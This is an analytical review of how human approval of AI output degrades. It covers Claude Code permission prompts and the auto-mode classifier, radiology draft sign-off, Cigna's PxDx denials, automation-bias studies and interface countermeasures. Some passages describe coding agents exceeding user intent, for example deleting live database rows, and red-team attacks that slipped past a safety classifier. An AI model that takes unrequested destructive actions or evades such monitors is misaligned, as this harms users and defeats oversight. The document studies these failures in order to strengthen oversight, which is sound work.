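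| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both had needed to agree before a command could run, they would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937, so human approval would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

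Habituation predicts this pattern, but testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. These professionals may have already learned to click through such prompts in their ordinary work, cared little about a test environment, or failed to recognise the danger. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Some of the later drop may reflect which testers got that far. Anthropic does not report how many testers saw the command late or whether its timing was random. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach fifty prompts, the late group would have included a larger share of them even if no one's behavior had changed.

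With this many testers, sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. It is less certain that the figure applies in other settings, because the prompts showed coding commands, not reports, and the testers were not risking projects of their own. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in its announcement making auto mode the default on several subscription plans.

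The classifier may also be suited to catching obviously dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. In the August announcement, Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

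Evidence from real projects supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users had real work at stake, but they were not randomly assigned a mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

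### When approving almost everything is correct

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same announcement. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex, but the rate may also be high because most commands are harmless and should be approved.

The users' 97% approval rate doesn't show whether they review commands carefully. If 10 commands in 10,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all commands, and someone who never looks at the screen approves 100%. By this standard, the real users might even be too cautious. The useful measure is how often people approve requests they should refuse. In the experiment, they did so 910 times out of 1,053.

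Reading every prompt may not be worth the time. If each takes ten seconds to read, 1,000 prompts take about 2.8 hours. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, careful reading saves time only if the damage from that one command would take more than 2.8 hours to repair. An overwritten scratch file would take less, but a live customer database could easily take more. However, a person who saves time by clicking without reading treats both commands the same way.

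Neither version of the reply helps much with AI-drafted reports, because faults are far more common in them. In the chest X-ray comparison that Huang, Zhu and Ni describe, readers judged 29.5% of AI reports unacceptable. If a radiologist signed 97% of drafts of that quality unchanged, she would catch at most about a tenth of the faulty ones, even if every draft she altered was faulty.

This comparison probably exaggerates the number of real faults, since the same readers also rejected 26.7% of the radiologists' own reports. Even if only 10% of the drafts were faulty, though, she would have missed at least 70% of the faulty ones. For reports, a very high rate of unchanged approval is a reason to investigate.

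### Permission prompts and plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which outline the work it intends to do, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. These are the same people using the same product, so they evidently do more than click "yes" when the request is a plan.

Several differences could explain the gap. A permission prompt shows one command and interrupts a task, and a developer may see hundreds in a day. A plan usually arrives at a natural pause and concerns work the user has just asked for. A bad plan will waste the user's own time, and refusing it is easy because the agent can draw up another.

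The 39% figure shows that people respond to what a plan contains, but it doesn't measure how many of the plan's faults they find. A user may reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong database or does more than necessary, and may approve another that contains a serious mistake.

Signing a whole report has something in common with both. A report is long, like a plan, but it is the final product of the work. The radiologist is professionally responsible for it and expects to change it. At Northwestern, edits to a typical chest draft amounted to about 31% of its words. Even if many of the changes were matters of style, that much editing suggests that radiologists were not approving drafts automatically.

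Sixty normal chest X-rays produce sixty drafts with nearly the same sentences in the same order, and the same sign-off button at the end. After the fortieth "No pneumothorax", the radiologist may give the phrase no more attention than a familiar dialog box. An auditor who signs two long papers a month is probably much less likely to approve them out of habit. The kind of document probably matters less than how often it comes, how similar the copies are and how rarely anything is wrong. As drafting models improve, errors will become rarer, and reviewers will be more likely to approve any kind of report automatically.

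Splitting a report's approval into many smaller ones may make people more likely to stop reading what they sign. If a hospital requires a signature for each section, for example, the reviewer makes a dozen decisions about short texts instead of one decision about a long text.

An experiment could show which case a particular department resembles. Researchers would put a seeded error, a known mistake that they remove before release, into one held draft per session. They would place it early or late at random and count how often the radiologist corrected it. A steady correction rate from the first report to the fiftieth would suggest that she was still judging each report on its contents, while a fall like the one in Anthropic's experiment would suggest that she was treating them as prompts.

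The researchers would also need to rule out tiredness. They could switch half of the radiologists to an unfamiliar report layout late in the session. If habituation was the problem, that group's performance should recover, but a new layout would do little for exhausted radiologists. Timing and eye-tracking records would also help separate radiologists who didn't read a draft from those who read it but missed its errors.

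### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People's habits also change over months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared newer and more experienced users in records of Claude Code sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rose to more than 40%.

Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn is the agent's work between starting and stopping. Inattention alone would not explain this increase, since it should lead to fewer interruptions. Anthropic interprets it as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

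The figures are consistent with that account but don't prove it. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. New users also start with manual approval because it was the product's default, so part of the change may be people finding the settings. Not every interruption prevents a mistake, either. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), while in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

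Anthropic therefore argues that a regulation requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It says regulators should aim to put people in a position to intervene when it matters.

This is a good reason not to ask a radiologist to approve each image a drafting AI opens or each paragraph it writes, but a poor reason to drop sign-off. A developer watching an agent can often undo its last edit and can run the code to see whether it works. A radiologist can't undo what an emergency physician did after reading a mistaken report, and she has no quick way to test a sentence about a lung. Anthropic itself cautions that the shift towards monitoring may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking the output requires as much expertise as producing it. A hospital should therefore save the radiologist's limited attention for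 approving the report's release.

### Batch sign-off at Cigna

The best-known dispute over signatures of this kind comes from American health insurance and predates today's AI drafting tools. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", a system at the insurer Cigna. Software checked the test or treatment on a doctor's bill against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. When the two did not match, the claim went to a Cigna medical director, a physician who decides whether the company should refuse payment.

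Former employees said these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. Internal documents from 2022 showed more than 300,000 denials in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period. At one minute per claim, the work would have taken her about 2,000 hours, roughly a full working year.

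Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these letters after a $350 vitamin D test. The letter called the test medically unnecessary, although it had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been justified, and Cigna eventually paid. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so most wrong decisions would never come back to the doctor who signed them.

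Cigna disputes much of this account. Cigna (2023) described PxDx in a July press release as a way to speed up payment for a small number of fairly cheap procedures. In a longer statement, Cigna says the system covers about 50 tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically and only matches codes, without AI. It adds that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care, and that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports that, according to the company, a physician reviews each of these claims individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. But capping the size of a batch does not limit how fast a doctor can approve it.

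The reporting led to official inquiries. By May 2023, ProPublica reported, a US House committee had asked Cigna for documents, including any legal analyses of the process. Cigna welcomed the chance to explain PxDx to regulators.

Members of Cigna health plans sued in California in July 2023, arguing that an algorithm decided medical necessity even though their plans promised decisions "by a Medical Director". Cigna answered that its system satisfied the plans because doctors operated it. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025), finding that the plain language of the plans did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

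The ruling dismissed several other claims and did not establish what Cigna's doctors did. At that stage, a court asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed two months later, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

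The case is still open. On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a deadline of 11 January 2027 for Cigna's response. It gives 30 November 2027 as the trial date. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

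Even if ProPublica's account is entirely accurate, PxDx is not a clear example of habituation. Doctors who never saw the patients' files had little to pay attention to, and Cigna sent them monthly scorecards of how many cases they had handled. By this account, the system itself made fast approval the normal way to work. Habituation can bring a careful reviewer to a similar pace without anyone planning it, and the signatures would look the same.

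### Why a touch is no different from a click

A signing device keeps software from approving a draft, but it does much less to stop a person from approving one without thinking. In Anthropic's experiment, human testers made all 910 mistaken approvals. If they had touched a security key as readily as they clicked, every approval would have come with valid evidence of user presence, and a hardware interlock would have let all 910 commands through.

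Reaching for a hardware key might make some people pause, at least in the first few days, though Anthropic did not test this. Research on security warnings gives reason to expect the effect to fade, since a key without a screen flashes the same light for a dangerous report as for a harmless one. Entering a PIN can become just as automatic, because most people can type a familiar one while thinking about something else, and the device checks only the digits.

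Requiring a separate touch for each report prevents a reviewer from approving fifty documents with one click. But ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, and a touch takes about a second, so the requirement would hardly have slowed them. At that speed, a radiologist could touch once for each of sixty unread reports and sign them all in 72 seconds.

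## Why reviewers who read the draft still miss its errors

Reviewers can read a draft carefully and still miss its errors because they see its answer before forming their own. A radiologist may spend three minutes on one chest X-ray, read every sentence of the draft, look at both lungs, and still sign "No pneumothorax" when the image shows a thin rim of air at the top of the left lung. The draft affects both where she looks and how she interprets what she sees. Habituation doesn't explain her mistake, because she is paying attention. Timestamps can show that a radiologist who signs sixty reports in 72 seconds hasn't read them, but they won't reveal this kind of error.

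This is automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation and later in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. The effect may not require a machine. In one experiment the review describes, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. A trainee's draft can presumably mislead a supervisor in the same way.

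### How a draft steers the reading

People who start from a suggested answer tend to adjust it too little, an effect called anchoring. Suppose the radiologist, looking at the image alone, would notice a faint line near the top of the lung and put the chance of a pneumothorax at 40%. If she has just read "No pneumothorax", she may see the same line but take it for a fold of skin.

Some discounting is reasonable, because the draft is evidence too. The Northwestern software missed 9 of 33 pneumothoraxes, and HealthDay (2025) gives its specificity, the share of other X-rays that it correctly left unflagged, as 99.9%. If those rates apply to her patient, the odds of a pneumothorax after a negative draft are

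$$\frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{9/33}{0.999} \approx 0.18,$$

or a chance of about 15%. But the average miss rate is the wrong one to use for a faint line, because nearly all of the software's misses were faint or doubtful cases. If it misses, say, 80% of the faint ones, the chance falls only from 40% to about 35%, and she should hardly change her mind. A reviewer who trusts the draft according to its overall record will trust it too much in the hard cases, where she most needs her own judgement.

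A draft can also make the reviewer search less. "Small left pneumothorax" tells her where to look, and she can accept or reject it within seconds. To check "The lungs are clear", she has to search both lungs, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save. Sánchez suggests that this difference in effort may explain why AI has helped doctors more when it marks a spot on an image than when it offers a diagnosis in fluent prose, though nobody has tested the idea directly.

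Omissions are even harder for a reviewer to catch. A false "No pneumothorax" at least reminds her that pneumothorax is a possibility, but if the draft doesn't mention the ribs, nothing in it prompts her to look for a fracture. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, likewise says that clinicians have to recognise what is absent, whereas other errors are on the page for them to correct.

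### Ten readers and the cancers an AI missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in breast screening. Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with Lunit, a commercial AI program that scores suspicious areas from 0 to 100. It marked every area that scored 10 or more.

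The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on 14 of the 20 healthy mammograms.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six. This is a drop of 32 percentage points, or about 45% relative to the unaided result. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, incorrectly calls it "32 percent".

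Eye tracking showed that readers searched slightly less on these cases with the AI, making 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes on one part of the image) per second, compared with 0.47 without it. The difference is statistically significant, but over 25 seconds it amounts to about 11 fixations instead of 12, which seems too little to explain such a large fall in detection by itself. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, as anchoring would predict. The published averages don't show how often that happened.

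Fixations were also slightly shorter on one group of cases, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports this result for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports it for the healthy mammograms with false marks. Hall quotes the researchers as interpreting it as a "quicker, more superficial review" of the false marks.

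With AI, readers' median specificity on those healthy mammograms (the share they correctly judged healthy) rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie describes one normal case in which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area alone, but only two did with the AI, even though it displayed three false marks. The scores on those marks were low (35, 35 and 10), which may have reassured readers.

The readers may also have become less willing to call anything suspicious in the second round, which would explain why they found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Everyone read without AI first, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the AI from a change in the readers' threshold. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found a similar pattern in another test with many cancers, with AI support lowering sensitivity by 7%, raising specificity by 28% and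 cutting reading time by 38%. A higher threshold is still a problem for a patient with cancer, but it is a different problem from the reader being misled about a particular image.

Searching less doesn't always do harm. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they found cancer more accurately. This way of searching is efficient, but it becomes dangerous when the AI fails to mark the right place. By contrast, in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, boxes around suspected abnormalities made radiologists read for longer and cover more of the lungs.

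### How far experience helps

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes an earlier mammography experiment, which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale that guides what doctors do next. For each mammogram, the researchers displayed a suggested category that they presented as an AI's but had prepared themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

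| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but the most experienced group still chose the wrong category in more than half of the cases with bad advice.

These gaps overstate the harm, however, because they compare cases with right and wrong advice, not the same cases with and without advice. Correct suggestions probably led some radiologists to answers they would not have reached alone, so accuracy without advice may lie between the two columns.

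In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on twenty scans with and without AI. Half of the scans had at least one false mark. Without the AI, the three least experienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings of the falsely marked places. With the AI, they were certain in 7 of 30. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 both with and without the AI.

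Experience may therefore protect better against a false finding than against a missed one. A specialist can inspect a marked artery and recognise a harmless loop, but when the AI misses an aneurysm, no mark prompts her to look closely. Taib's readers missed cancers despite their long experience. The comparison is tentative because each of Kim's groups had only three readers.

The aneurysm readers' comments help explain the asymmetry. Many assumed the makers had tuned the software to miss as little as possible, so they worried little about what it might have overlooked. Two said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked finding even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk. A doctor may have to defend overruling a mark, but nobody asks her to justify agreeing when the software marks nothing.

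The AI also helped the least experienced readers, who found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. A hospital that removed the software to prevent automation bias would lose that benefit.

### When the machine writes sentences

A reviewer of a drafted report has to judge sentences as well as images. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For half of them, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately, although every participant had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The physicians were diagnosing cases rather than approving drafts, but they also had to notice mistakes in plausible text.

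*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* studied a task closer to sign-off. Six emergency physicians used AI drafts to write discharge notes. An audit of 50 drafts found six omissions and one invented passage, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted the passage, but the least experienced left it in.

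When the same physicians wrote notes for those six cases without AI, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes, which suggests that many of the missing details seemed unimportant to them. This makes the omissions less alarming than they sound, but it also makes omissions hard to study, because an auditor has to decide what a complete note should have contained, and competent doctors disagree about that.

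Whether reviewers catch an error depends heavily on how it looks on the page. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, so a reader can spot the error without knowing anything about the patient. A fluent AI draft can be wrong in every important respect without any odd wording to alert the reader.

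Replies to patients' messages can hide errors in the same way. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test on messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17, some written by a parent or other proxy. GPT-4 identified the proxy in 76% of those cases. In the rest, a polite and medically correct reply could still address the wrong person, and a physician would notice only by checking the original message. The model disclosed unrequested confidential information in fewer than 1% of cases.

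*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In pilots with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. Researchers commonly measured how much the text changed. This doesn't show whether the clinician corrected a dangerous error or just the tone, and a heavily edited reply can still contain a serious mistake.

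### Studies that found no loss of accuracy

Several studies of drafted radiology reports, including the one at Northwestern, found a benefit or no measurable harm. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited real AI drafts produced higher-quality reports than those who wrote their own, with average scores of 4.36 and 4.12. A senior radiologist then revised and approved the reports before anyone used them.

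In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists reported 50 X-rays with and without AI suggestions, and the quality of their reports stayed about the same. Those who accepted more suggestions saved more time, up to 27%. The study is too small to rule out that they also accepted a few more mistakes.

In an early experiment, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), Acosta, Dogra and colleagues gave three readers 20 chest CT scans with simulated AI drafts, half of which contained one to three planted errors. Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the standard method to 435 seconds with the drafts, and serious errors were no more common in the final reports. But the standard method began with a template that described every organ as normal, so its readers saw much the same reassuring sentence as they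 would in an AI draft that omitted a lung nodule. Because both methods started from text that could anchor the reader, the comparison could not show how readers would have done with a blank page.

The strongest evidence in AI's favour again comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez summarises, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The rate of cancers that surfaced before the next screening round was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. It should have been higher with AI if readers had been overlooking many more cancers because the AI did not flag them.

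### Why the results differ

These findings are compatible with Taib's because total accuracy depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how readers respond to its errors. Suppose radiologists working alone find 75 of 100 cancers. With AI, they find 85% of the cancers it marks but only 43% of those it misses, a drop of 32 points as in Taib's experiment. If the AI misses 10 of the 100, the radiologists find about 81, six more than before. If it misses 35, the same proportion as in Taib's test, they find about 70, five fewer. In both cases, the readers are equally prone to automation bias, and patients whose cancers the AI misses are worse off than if the radiologists had worked alone, even when the average improves.

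A study that compares only the overall quality of reports can't show whether reviewers catch faulty drafts, because good drafts may raise the average enough to hide the faulty ones they missed. Neither the Northwestern study nor the DeepSeek study reported separately what happened to the faulty drafts.

Sánchez cautions that the error rate in Dratsch's experiment, 12 of 40, is far above that of systems in clinical use. The objection is fair for software that marks mammograms but weaker for drafted reports. In the chest X-ray comparison that Huang, Zhu and Ni describe, readers rejected AI reports at about that 12-in-40 rate, and radiologists' reports nearly as often.

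The kind of error also matters. Planted errors tend to be clear-cut because the researchers have to be able to score them, while the Northwestern software mostly missed findings that were small or doubtful. A physician who treated the patient can easily remove an invented splint from the draft, but a radiologist reading a stranger's scan has no memory of the patient to check the draft against.

People also behave differently in a test. A false alarm in an experiment harms nobody, and volunteers who suspect that the set contains many cancers will look for them. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reading without AI found markedly more of the cancers than the original screening had, but also raised markedly more false alarms. In real screening, fewer than ten women per 1,000 have cancer, and most results that flag nothing are correct.

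That could make automation bias either weaker or stronger in daily work. A radiologist with a patient's life at stake may search more carefully than a volunteer. But she may also have used the software for a year without seeing it fail, which is a better reason for trust than Dratsch's ten correct examples. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, warns in an editorial on Taib's study (quoted by Hall) that even experienced readers used to a good system might not notice when an update to the AI or the mammography machine makes it worse.

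## Measures that keep reviewers attentive, and their costs

A radiologist who signs by reflex needs different help from one who reads carefully but follows the draft. Fewer or less familiar prompts may regain the first radiologist's attention. The second is already paying attention, so she is more likely to benefit from forming her own view before seeing the draft, or from having a colleague do so. Researchers have tested versions of these measures, though mostly on people who were installing software, solving set tasks or prescribing drugs. All of the measures take time, so using them to protect one patient can delay treatment for another.

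### Fewer holds

The simplest remedy is to ask for the reviewer's attention less often. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, and notes that many such alerts are not clinically relevant. Clinicians are right to dismiss irrelevant alerts, but doing so gets them into the habit of dismissing others. If 20 of 1,000 alerts matter, a doctor who reads one has a 2% chance of learning something useful. If the hospital removes 800 of the useless ones, that chance rises to 10%. But someone has to choose which alerts to remove, and may remove a few that would have prevented an injury.

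One option is to interrupt people only for actions that can't be undone. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built a file system for coding agents on this principle. An agent can change files without asking, but the changes stay in a separate area until the user reviews and accepts them. The system interrupts the user only for sensitive requests, such as reading a private key, which can't be reversed. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves in 8. In the other 3, the changes were still awaiting review, and the user could reject them if she noticed the problem.

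A hospital can omit prompts during drafting and review the held report once at the end. That review needs to be thorough because it has to catch every error.

### Letting a classifier choose the drafts

A hospital could use a second AI model, a classifier, to select which drafts a radiologist sees. She would read fewer drafts, and a larger share of them would be faulty, so she would have more reason to look for mistakes.

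Whether this catches more errors depends on three rates. Let $s$ be the share of faulty drafts that the classifier flags, $c_0$ the reviewer's catch rate when she reads every draft, and $c_1$ her catch rate when she reads only the flagged ones. The classifier helps if

$$s \times c_1 > c_0.$$

If a radiologist reads 1,000 drafts, 100 of them faulty, and catches half of the faulty ones, she stops 50. If a classifier flags 200 of the drafts, including 80 of the faulty ones, and she reads only those 200, she has to catch 62.5% of the faulty drafts she reads to do as well as before. At a 75% catch rate, she stops 60, and at 160 seconds per study her reading time falls from about 44 hours to 9.

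Measures that keep reviewers attentive are easier to justify where people catch almost nothing, as with the coding commands that Anthropic showed to 1,053 testers. For radiology drafts, $c_0$ and $c_1$ are mostly unknown.

Selection also introduces a new kind of error, because faulty drafts that aren't flagged go out unread. In this example there are 20. The hospital has given up the interlock for all unflagged drafts, since nobody signs them off, and it has no reviewer to ask about them. The 20 may also be the worst ones to miss, because if the classifier learned from images and reports similar to those used for the drafting model, both may fail to detect the same faint pneumothorax.

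The hospital can lower the threshold at which the classifier flags a draft. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), the experimental psychologist Michael Bernstein describes the trade-off for AI that decides which scans need a radiologist. With a more cautious threshold, the AI wrongly clears fewer scans but leaves more for people to read, and at the most cautious setting the radiologist is back to reading every scan.

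An update can introduce new errors while fixing old ones. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack the classifier in its coding agent, strengthened the classifier, and then had Apollo test it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. A hospital that rechecked only the old failures after an update would not find the new ones.

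The same product goes back to asking the user if its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress. A reporting system could similarly send every draft to a radiologist when the share of flagged drafts changes suddenly.

For AI-drafted reports, it is safer to hold every draft and use the classifier to decide which ones get extra scrutiny. This saves much less time, and it tempts reviewers to skim the rest, especially if the worklist labels them "low risk". The software should probably mark only the drafts that need extra scrutiny, and word the mark modestly.

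### Prompts that change or demand an action

A prompt that looks different each time is harder to recognise and dismiss at a glance. Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that people became habituated more slowly to "polymorphic" security warnings, which vary in appearance, than to unchanging ones, both in brain scans and in a three-week test on mobile devices. However, *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) describes earlier research in which a new warning design made people more alert, but their habituation returned when the old design did. Varying the look is easy, but a sign-off screen whose buttons move around can cause mistakes.

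Bravo-Lillo's team tested a stronger measure, which stops people from proceeding until they have waited or done something with the important text. In the first of three online experiments, 2,277 people who thought they were reviewing games saw a request to install software. The request listed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others.

With an ordinary dialog, 63% installed the genuine software and 61% installed the fake, so the publisher's name made almost no difference. Another version ran a yellow highlight from the "install" option to the publisher's name and disabled the option for five seconds. Installations of the fake fell to 31%, while 60% still installed the genuine software. A good prompt should work this way, preventing bad approvals without discouraging many good ones.

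People can notice a problem and still not act on it. Of the 96 people who had to retype the fake publisher's name, 31 installed the software anyway, and 23 of those 31 could afterwards pick the misspelt name from a list. In pilot tests, people who did this often explained that they had antivirus software and felt safe. A radiologist who believes that the emergency physician will look at the image herself may reason the same way.

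The third experiment directly tested habituation. The researchers asked 872 people to answer as many copies of one dialog as they could in five minutes. For the first two and a half minutes, only "yes" worked, and a line of text showed the number of dialogs so far. Then the line changed to an instruction to press "no" to finish early. The table shows the share of people who pressed "no" the first time the instruction appeared.

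| What people had to do before pressing "yes" | Pressed "no" at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% |
| Nothing, but the text was yellow on black | 15% |
| Wait while a highlight moved to the text | 59% |
| Wait while the text appeared gradually | 56% |
| Move the pointer across the text | 58% |
| Retype the text | 74% |

People with the ordinary dialog clicked through many more copies, which might have made them more habituated. But a separate group who saw only 22 copies, about as many as the people who had to wait or act, did no better (13%). Colour alone had seemed to help in the first experiment, but it did very little once people were used to the dialog.

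About a quarter of the people in the retyping group pressed "yes" the first time, even though they first had to type out the instruction to press "no". A few may have done so deliberately, and one participant said the task was fun. The others had copied the instruction without taking in what it meant.

The follow-up experiment, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues' *Harder to Ignore?*, compared people's responses after light and heavy repetition. With an ordinary dialog, the share who responded to the change fell to a third after heavy repetition. Some of the designs that delayed people also became less effective with repetition, but the two that made people interact with the changed text did not. This is the best evidence that requiring a relevant action stays effective longer than imposing a wait.

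The delay shrinks over time but doesn't disappear. The first pointer swipe took a median of 37 seconds, mostly because people had to learn what to do, and later ones took less than five. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues put the remaining delay at three to four seconds. At that rate, sixty reports a day would take up to four extra minutes. A longer wait is not necessarily better. When the researchers doubled the delay on a request for file access from five seconds to ten, people granted fewer dangerous requests but also fewer harmless ones, although these groups were small.

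In these experiments, only one line of text mattered and the software could identify it, which is rarely true of a report. Structured fields can make a radiologist address a few dangerous findings before she signs, but they can't cover everything a chest X-ray might show. Actions unrelated to the content, such as typing "I confirm", are likely to become as automatic as entering a PIN. Some police systems require a minimum amount of editing, which carries a similar risk.

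### A first opinion before the draft appears

None of these prompts does much to reduce anchoring, because the radiologist has already read "No pneumothorax" by the time she has to act. A more direct remedy is to display the draft only after she has looked at the images and recorded what she sees. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" makes people stop and consider alternatives.

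For the patient from the emergency department, the radiologist might open the X-ray and enter "small left pneumothorax" in a short form. The software would then reveal the draft, detect that it contradicts her entry, and hold the report until she resolves the difference. She could still defer to the draft, but she would have to abandon an opinion she had written down. Without this step, she might never have formed one.

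Zana Buçinca and colleagues ran the best-known test in 2021. Some of their designs made people give their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, or wait for the advice to appear. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), forcing designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. Outside the laboratory, frustrated people can complain to a manager until the measure is removed.

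Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews several of them. In one experiment, 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, and three forcing measures failed to reduce bias. The measures did worst with people who take little pleasure in effortful thinking, which psychologists call low "need for cognition". A hospital therefore can't assume that a measure that helps volunteers who enjoy such thinking will help all of its night-shift staff.

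Showing all of the AI's answer sometimes works better than hiding part of it. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which people were less likely to accept wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, and least likely when they saw a complete solution. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

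This last result suggests where explanations could help with drafted reports. A link from "small left pneumothorax" to a spot on the image makes that finding quick to check. A reviewer checking "The lungs are clear" still has to search both lungs, because there is no single spot to link to. A first opinion is therefore most valuable for negative statements, which explanations help least with.

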